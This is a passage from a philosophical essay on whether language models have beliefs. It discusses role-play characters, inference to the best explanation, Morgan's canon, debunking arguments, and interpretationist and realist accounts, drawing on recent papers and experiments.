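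Smolin and Wilder's results were typically around 0.5, so the shared reasoning explained about half of the variation within a case. The calculation ignores differences between cases, and all the instances might agree that one patient is very sick and another is healthy, so the result doesn't mean that the other half of a model's opinion comes from its weights.

A related test used a model's probability reports to predict its decisions, and its decisions to predict its reports. The predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the reports and decisions followed the same reasoning, but they usually had some success even when the two followed different reasoning about the same case.

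These results support attributing opinions about a particular case to instances, since an observer can predict an instance better by knowing what it has already written. They also fit the idea that instances inherit similar beliefs from their shared weights. However, the instances had also read the same record, and another model would probably give a very sick patient a high probability of disease too. To find out what the weights contribute, researchers could check whether one model's answers predict its own decisions better than another model's.

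The results don't favour instances over threads, because a new model that took over would receive the same written reasoning. If researchers switched models after the reasoning was written and the new model's answers still clustered in the same way, the written reasoning would explain most of the clustering.

### Whether a character's beliefs are beliefs

An actor playing Macbeth says he sees a dagger but believes he is on a stage. We don't attribute Macbeth's beliefs to anyone, because the actor has beliefs of his own that explain what he says. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, a chatbot has no beliefs of its own that explain what its characters say. We could conclude either that the characters' beliefs are the real ones or that there are no real beliefs.

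Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is no real believer. On their view, the assistant believes that Paris is the capital of France only in the sense that Macbeth sees a dagger, as a character in a fiction. No actor plays the assistant, but that doesn't make the character real, just as a novel's characters wouldn't become real if a machine had written it.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the other answer. They imagine two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a bard. You could predict much of what happens by attributing beliefs to the queen, but you could do at least as well by attributing them to Roberta, who knows what the queen is like and wants an enjoyable game. Roberta's beliefs also explain what happens when she breaks character, so there is no need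 to add the queen's mind to those of the players.

Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot has no equivalent of Roberta. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and outside the usual dialogue format, a model's output often makes no sense as the behaviour of an agent. They therefore think that the best predictions come from attributing beliefs to the character itself. They contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking, but two users can make the same prediction about an assistant and check it.

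Keeling and Street hold that the character exists in the exchange between the user and one or more models, so it is part of a larger system and can survive a change of model. They don't extend this to every character. If a user types only "You are a pirate", the model may produce only clichés that can be explained without beliefs. Their argument depends on interpretationism, which they assume rather than defend.

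Sturgeon and colleagues looked for signs of a character's beliefs inside the model. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras, then used a truth probe to test falsehoods that these people would have believed. For Darwin, one such falsehood was that a substance called the aether carries light waves. They set the probe's scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also wrote such claims into the model's own replies, challenged the claims, and asked questions whose answers depended on them.

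| Method | Movement towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The deeper training started from a written description of the character's outlook and included self-descriptions in the character's voice. The misaligned model was tested on different statements, including denials of historical atrocities, so its figures aren't strictly comparable. Telling a model to play a character also changed its internal representation of truth very little, although the model always identified itself as that character. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may detect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Beckmann and Butlin also cite work by Andrew Lampinen and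 colleagues in which an internal marker of truth did change with the persona.

This evidence suggests that Aristotle is more like Roberta's queen than Keeling and Street's argument might imply. If the director stops the scene and asks for help with the lighting, the chatbot will normally drop the role. An observer would expect this if they thought an assistant was pretending to be Aristotle, but not if they attributed the beliefs to Aristotle. So the beliefs belong to the assistant by Keeling and Street's own standard.

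The assistant is harder to treat as a role in the same way, because the model may have no more stable character to return to. Shanahan and colleagues can still call the assistant a role, since people can talk a chatbot out of being it. But the deeper character training shows that a model can come to defend a character's opinions and reason from them. If developers trained a character so thoroughly that the model never dropped it, saying that the model was only playing a role would no longer help predict what it would do.

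## Inference to the best explanation as the standard of evidence

If one person says that a chatbot believes the Earth stands still and another says it is only playing Aristotle, they are offering rival explanations of the same words. Philosophers use the term "inference to the best explanation" for accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Gilbert Harman introduced the term in 1965, but the practice is ordinary, as when a doctor sees a rash and a fever and diagnoses measles.

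Applied to belief, the inference looks like this:

1. A system behaves in a certain way.
2. If it had a certain belief, that would explain the behaviour well.
3. No available rival explains the behaviour as well.
4. Therefore, the system probably has the belief.

The first step has to describe the behaviour in terms a sceptic could accept. For example, it can say that a nursing robot went to the drawer, but not that it remembered where the pills were, which already credits the robot with a mind. The third step needs real rivals to the belief explanation, such as a timer that sends the robot to that drawer at nine every morning. We can test between the two by letting the robot watch a nurse move the pills to a cupboard. A belief about the pills should then send it to the cupboard, while a timer will still send it to the drawer.

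The best available explanation also has to be good enough to accept. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot. Suppose the robot goes to the cupboard on two mornings, the drawer on two and the linen room on the fifth. A belief about the pills may explain this slightly better than a timer does, but it would be wiser to look for another explanation than to accept either.

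### Keeling and Street's case for credences

Keeling and Street set aside a language model's reports of its own confidence as evidence that it has credences. When a person says she is 90% sure, we assume that her confidence helped to produce the report. A model has learned to imitate human text by mechanisms that differ from those behind human speech, so it might produce the same report without having any confidence. This is a debunking explanation, one that accounts for belief-like behaviour in a way that removes the reason to infer a belief from it. Keeling and Street leave open that a model's reports could be evidence in the right circumstances, but nobody yet understands what those circumstances are.

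Keeling and Street find it more promising to ask what explains the things models can do. They compare this to Hilary Putnam's argument for believing in unobservable things such as electrons. Putnam argued that theories that include electrons predict so well that it would be a miracle if their claims about electrons weren't roughly true. In Keeling and Street's example, a model moves through a simulated environment by giving commands such as "move left", gets feedback in text, and then describes the layout in detail. Perhaps the best explanation is that the model has internal states corresponding to degrees of confidence about where things are.

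Keeling and Street think this inference is premature. The model might instead have learned statistical patterns in language that let it predict the right words in spatial tasks. They accept that probes can extract information about truth from a model's activations, but attitudes other than belief could make this possible. If a model's desires happened to be stronger for true propositions than for false ones, a probe could predict truth from the desires. Even if the states are belief-like, they might not come in degrees, as credences do. Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive.

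Experiments since July 2024 bear on each of these doubts. "Statistical patterns" is too vague to test as a rival explanation, because anything a model learns from text depends on patterns in the text. A more precise explanation is that the model has learned separately what people write in each kind of situation. If so, changing one piece of information should not affect the model's answers to other questions. But the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted affected models' answers to many related questions, and when researchers replaced a model's features for Texas with features for California, it named a different state capital.

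The rival explanation, that the model's behavior reflects desires rather than beliefs, also looks weaker. Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's decisions about a patient from a single number, and the model recommended tests more readily when a missed case would do more harm. A model that merely wanted the patient to have kidney disease would have no reason to adjust its recommendations in this way. The number also varies by degree, as a credence should.

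"Inconclusive" is therefore too cautious a verdict on the claim that capable models have something that guides many of their decisions as a credence would. It still seems right for the claim Keeling and Street assessed, that models have the same kind of mental state as people, because several separate habits could produce much the same decisions.

### Morgan's canon

Psychologists who study animals have long faced this kind of choice. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could let himself out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn, and knew that Tony had first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, and had needed many more attempts before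 he could do it directly. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

If we applied Morgan's canon to chatbots, we would have to explain their behaviour by statistical patterns rather than beliefs whenever both explanations fitted the evidence. Critics doubt that we should always favour the same kind of explanation. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing to see human-like traits in animals that have them, the opposite mistake to anthropomorphism. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argues that we should follow the evidence and suspend judgement when it doesn't favour either explanation.

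The case of Clever Hans supports Fitzpatrick. Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and that he was responding to tiny movements questioners made when he reached the right number. Pfungst found a situation in which the two explanations predicted different results, so he didn't need to assume that reading movements is a lower faculty than arithmetic.

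Morgan's canon is also hard to apply to a language model. Morgan thought higher faculties had developed out of lower ones, so an animal could have the lower without the higher. Nobody has a similar scale for models. For example, it is unclear whether retrieving one of a million memorised answers is a lower faculty than working the answer out, since retrieval takes less reasoning but far more memory.

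### Comparing explanations with numbers

One can calculate how strongly the behaviour supports each explanation, instead of ranking faculties. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this for two ways of describing a system. A device description specifies the system's response to each input, while an agent description attributes a goal to the system and assumes that it acts more or less rationally to achieve it.

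Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a simple maze containing four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses its next move based only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. Described as an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons but sometimes makes a wrong move. They gave the two descriptions equal initial probability, then calculated how probable each made the triangle's path. The last column below follows from their figures.

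| What the triangle did | Better description | How many times more probable it made the path |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough | Agent | Nearly 100,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as strong evidence of a goal, because that balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions would be unlikely to lead there. In another run, the triangle changed its destination partway. The agent description did much better than the device description if it allowed for changes of goal, but worse if it didn't. A hypothesis may therefore do poorly only because nobody has worked it out properly.

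The random path is an example of van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem. The method gives the device description a probability of 92%, but only because it compares just two descriptions, both of which fit the path badly. A third description, on which the triangle moves in each of the four directions with a probability of one quarter, would make the path about 20 times more probable than the device description does.

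Orseau and colleagues infer goals rather than beliefs. Their agent knows the maze, and the only question is where it is going. But Bayes' rule works the same way for belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of belief after the evidence = odds before × P(E | belief) / P(E | no belief)

Here E is the evidence, and the fraction is how many times as likely the evidence is if the system has the belief as if it doesn't. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and the evidence is four times as likely if the system has the belief. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%.

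These numbers are invented, but they show how a debunking explanation works. If a model trained on human text would say "I'm 90% sure" whether or not it had credences, the fraction is close to 1 and the model's statement leaves the probability at about 10%. Two people can also agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether the system has the belief. After the first piece of evidence, someone who started at 50% would reach 80%, while someone who started at 10% would still think the system probably had no such belief.

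### When a debunking explanation competes with belief

People often say that a chatbot can't believe anything because it only multiplies matrices, predicts the next token or imitates human writers. Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street say in *Deflating Deflationism* that an explanation of this kind makes belief superfluous only if it is better than the explanation by belief and competes with it, so that accepting one means rejecting the other.

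Explaining behaviour by its mechanism often doesn't compete with explaining it by beliefs. You could explain why someone took an umbrella by describing the signals in her nerves, but she still took it because she believed it would rain. Anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out belief in a model has to say why nerve signals don't rule it out in people. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call the crudest version of this mistake the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic could object that the mechanism fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to show this, and that a sceptic who doesn't count understanding a question among the things a model does has assumed the conclusion.

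Some mechanisms do rule out belief. If a timer controls the nursing robot, nothing in the robot changes when a nurse moves the pills, so nothing in it could be a belief about where they are. Christian List, in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests a way to tell which level of explanation is right. On his account, a mental state causes an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. By this test, your intention to vote yes causes you to raise your arm, but the exact state of all your neurons doesn't, because you would still have raised your arm if a few of them had fired differently. Similarly, if the robot goes to the cupboard whenever it represents the pills as being there, and not otherwise, that representation explains its route better than a complete list of its activations.

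The mathematics in *Agents and Devices* raises the same issue. If the possible devices include every program, some of those programs will compute what an agent with a certain goal would do and then do it. A device description can then never do much worse than an agent description, because it can include the agent description.

The argument from the training objective has a similar weakness. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "predict the next token" covers a great many tasks. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", for example, a model has to do a small piece of logic or something that gives the same result. The objective doesn't determine which of these the model learned.

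Parsimony decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. Defenders of debunking arguments usually claim that their explanations are more parsimonious because they posit only matrix operations, not beliefs as well. Psychologists test whether children can keep track of what people believe with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Children pass if they say that Sally will look in the basket. If a model passes because it has this ability, it should also pass with other characters and objects. "It predicts the next token" is true whether the model passes or fails, so it can't be used to predict either result.

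A sceptic can predict that the model will fail if someone changes small details of the story. As Grzankowski and colleagues note, though, this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model is matching superficial patterns. That hypothesis doesn't follow from the fact that the model predicts tokens, and it is a proper rival to the belief explanation because it could turn out to be wrong.

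If the model fails the altered test, we still have to ask why. A student who passes her tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on other teachers' may have memorised the answers. Other failures are better explained in other ways. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" even though they know it was Noah's Ark. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which is more like bad eyesight than bad reasoning. It can also be unclear which failures matter. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but a model that felt no such discomfort would lack a belief only if the discomfort is part of what belief is.

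Imitation is the strongest debunking explanation, at least for what models say about themselves. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that a model may describe conscious experiences entirely because it was trained on human descriptions of them, and that this explanation competes with the explanation that it has such experiences. Imitation explains less when the evidence is a decision. To imitate a person who believes that the pills are in the cupboard, a model has to send a robot there, warn the next nurse and update the stock list. If the imitation succeeds in every situation, both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the sceptic needs some other reason to deny that the model has the belief.

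Other debunking arguments try to rule out belief or understanding as a possible explanation. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a model's text can't express an intention to communicate, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what readers think and want, especially when its posttraining rewards answers that people prefer. Bender and colleagues also assume that only a history of real conversation can produce understanding, but cognitive scientists haven't established this.

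### Newly coined names

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, gives an example of how a debunking explanation can succeed with one ability and run into difficulty with another. It starts from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Libraries pass on what people have written without believing any of it. If models are like this, the words they produce can have meaning only by inheriting it from human writers.

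A photocopied word can inherit its reference from the original. If a loose page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet because a chain of causes connects it to the biographer's use of the name.

This is harder to explain for a sentence that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its stock. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still means something. Its words inherit their meaning from earlier texts, and the program reliably preserves the grammar. A program that picked words at random might produce the same sentence by luck. The individual words would still have meanings, but Lederman and Mahowald think that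 the sentence as a whole would mean nothing.

So a model can produce new, meaningful sentences without having beliefs, and the debunking explanation succeeds. New names are harder to explain this way. Suppose you ask a chatbot to write a small program and it calls the program Brellow. Later it warns you that Brellow will crash if a file is empty. "Brellow" seems to refer to the program, but no human writer has used the word for it, so the word can't have inherited this reference from earlier use. If the chatbot has beliefs and intentions, we can easily explain the warning by saying that it intended "Brellow" to be the program's name and believes that the program has a fault.

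A defender of the library view could reply that ordinary software also names new things. A word processor may call a new document "Untitled 3" and then report that it couldn't save Untitled 3, and nobody concludes that it has beliefs. But the programmers decided that these labels would stand for documents, and nobody wrote such a rule for the chatbot. The defender might then say that the chatbot inherits the practice of naming from its training text, much as the simple program inherits grammar. Lederman and Mahowald argue that dealing with such cases makes the library view so complicated that it loses much of its appeal, and that the view predicts less than the explanation by belief.

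They conclude from this that if interpretationism is true, new names are evidence that models have beliefs, so anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that they do. Suppose your credence in interpretationism is 0.4. If it is true, you think the probability that models have beliefs is 0.5 before you consider new names and 0.8 afterwards. If it is false, you think the probability is 0.1 either way. Your overall credence that models have beliefs then rises from 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. You would still think it more likely than not that models have no beliefs.

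### Whether belief has to be the best explanation

An interpretationist may deny that attributing beliefs has to explain a system's behavior better than the alternatives do. Goldstein and Lederman's definition requires only that attributing beliefs predicts the system's actions sufficiently well, even if other explanations predict them too. For example, a programmer who can read every line of a chess program's code may still expect it to move its queen because it "thinks" the queen is under attack. Knowing how the program works doesn't make her prediction any less accurate, so it seems odd that this knowledge should make the attribution false.

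It is hard to say what counts as "sufficiently well" without comparing belief attribution with an alternative. Freedman and Toni's formula for predicting models' choices, for example, is impressive only because it did better than a much cruder rule. Interpretationists therefore also need alternatives for comparison, though only to show that attributing beliefs improves the predictions. They would still attribute beliefs to Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, and many people find this hard to accept.

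Realists such as List think that a system's beliefs and goals are facts about the system, and that successful explanation is only evidence for them. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability to drive. If we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that there is gravity. Realists can easily explain how our attributions could be wrong. They can also say that a prisoner who refuses to speak or move has many beliefs, even though we can predict that he will sit still without knowing any of them.

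Good explanations can be false. In the eighteenth century, many chemists explained heat as a fluid called caloric that flows from hot things to cold ones. The theory explained a good deal, but there is no such fluid. Realists about belief face the same risk, and they can't reduce it much unless they say what a belief is. If they say it is an internal representation with a certain role, researchers can look for one. If they say only that it is whatever makes the intentional stance work, it is unclear what is left to discover once the stance has worked.

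Grzankowski and colleagues start from everyday practice. If you had exchanged letters with someone for years and found her coherent, well informed and interested in the conversation, you would reasonably assume that she had a mind, even though you had never seen her. They think it would be arbitrary to refuse a chatbot the same assumption just because it is a machine. The assumption is a default that contrary evidence can defeat, and it covers only undemanding mental states, such as beliefs and desires, not conscious experience.

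One argument relies on a comparison between "belief" and "plant". Botanists concluded that kelp isn't a plant, but they started with the things people called plants, and they would have needed a strong justification for a definition that excluded half of them. Likewise, if huge numbers of people say that chatbots believe things, a theory of belief that implies they are all wrong should explain how they made that mistake.

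Something other than beliefs may well explain people's impression that a chatbot has them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They don't claim that every such impression is mistaken. But if people would have the impression whether or not the chatbot had beliefs, it is weak evidence that the chatbot has them.

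Grzankowski and colleagues say that if a model satisfies a plausible undemanding theory of belief, such as Fodor's, we can attribute beliefs to it in that sense, because it has a real but simpler kind of mental state. They don't claim that any such theory is true. But users can't observe the internal states that Fodor's theory requires, so how they talk about a model can't show that it has them. Researchers would have to find out by comparing explanations of what the model does.

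Cappelen and Dever go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. They start with what they think anyone can observe, which is that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They reason that anything that reliably answers questions about geography knows some geography, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They also argue that ChatGPT's answers are actions, that actions come from intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They claim only that each step is reasonable unless there is evidence against it, not that these connections hold by definition.

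They object to starting with a theory of mind. A biologist can find frogs in a pond and study them without first settling what makes something a frog. Similarly, we can learn whether Nora speaks Mandarin by letting Mandarin speakers talk to her, even though linguists still disagree about what a language is. These examples make the best case for their approach, since we usually find out what our friends believe without comparing hypotheses or consulting a theory.

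Inference to the best explanation also allows Cappelen and Dever to set aside thought experiments such as the Chinese room. If you find Jones standing over a body with a knife in his hand, you have good evidence that he is the murderer. He could be innocent, but you knew that already, and the bare possibility gives you no new reason to doubt his guilt. They say the same about the possibility that a system behaves as if it understands but doesn't. A sceptic would have to identify a feature that the room lacks, show that understanding requires it, and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

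Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on how good people are at detecting minds. They put our accuracy at well over 99%, because hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object. They accept that the early chatbot ELIZA may have fooled some people briefly. But in the best-known case, a company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. People have now talked to modern chatbots for far longer without losing the impression of a mind.

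Freire and colleagues object that models' accuracy can decline in long conversations, which makes the contrast with ELIZA less sharp than it looks. Their more important objection is that a model that stays consistent might only be better at producing the illusion.

Our record with neighbours and refrigerators doesn't answer this second objection. Until recently, everything that could hold a long, sensible conversation was a person, so people never had to distinguish a speaker with beliefs from a fluent system without them. Cappelen and Dever may still be right about what ChatGPT believes. But someone who doubts it can argue that training on human text produces the fluency without the beliefs, and more conversation of the same kind won't show which explanation is correct. Pfungst faced a similar problem with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, and settled it by changing who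 asked the questions.
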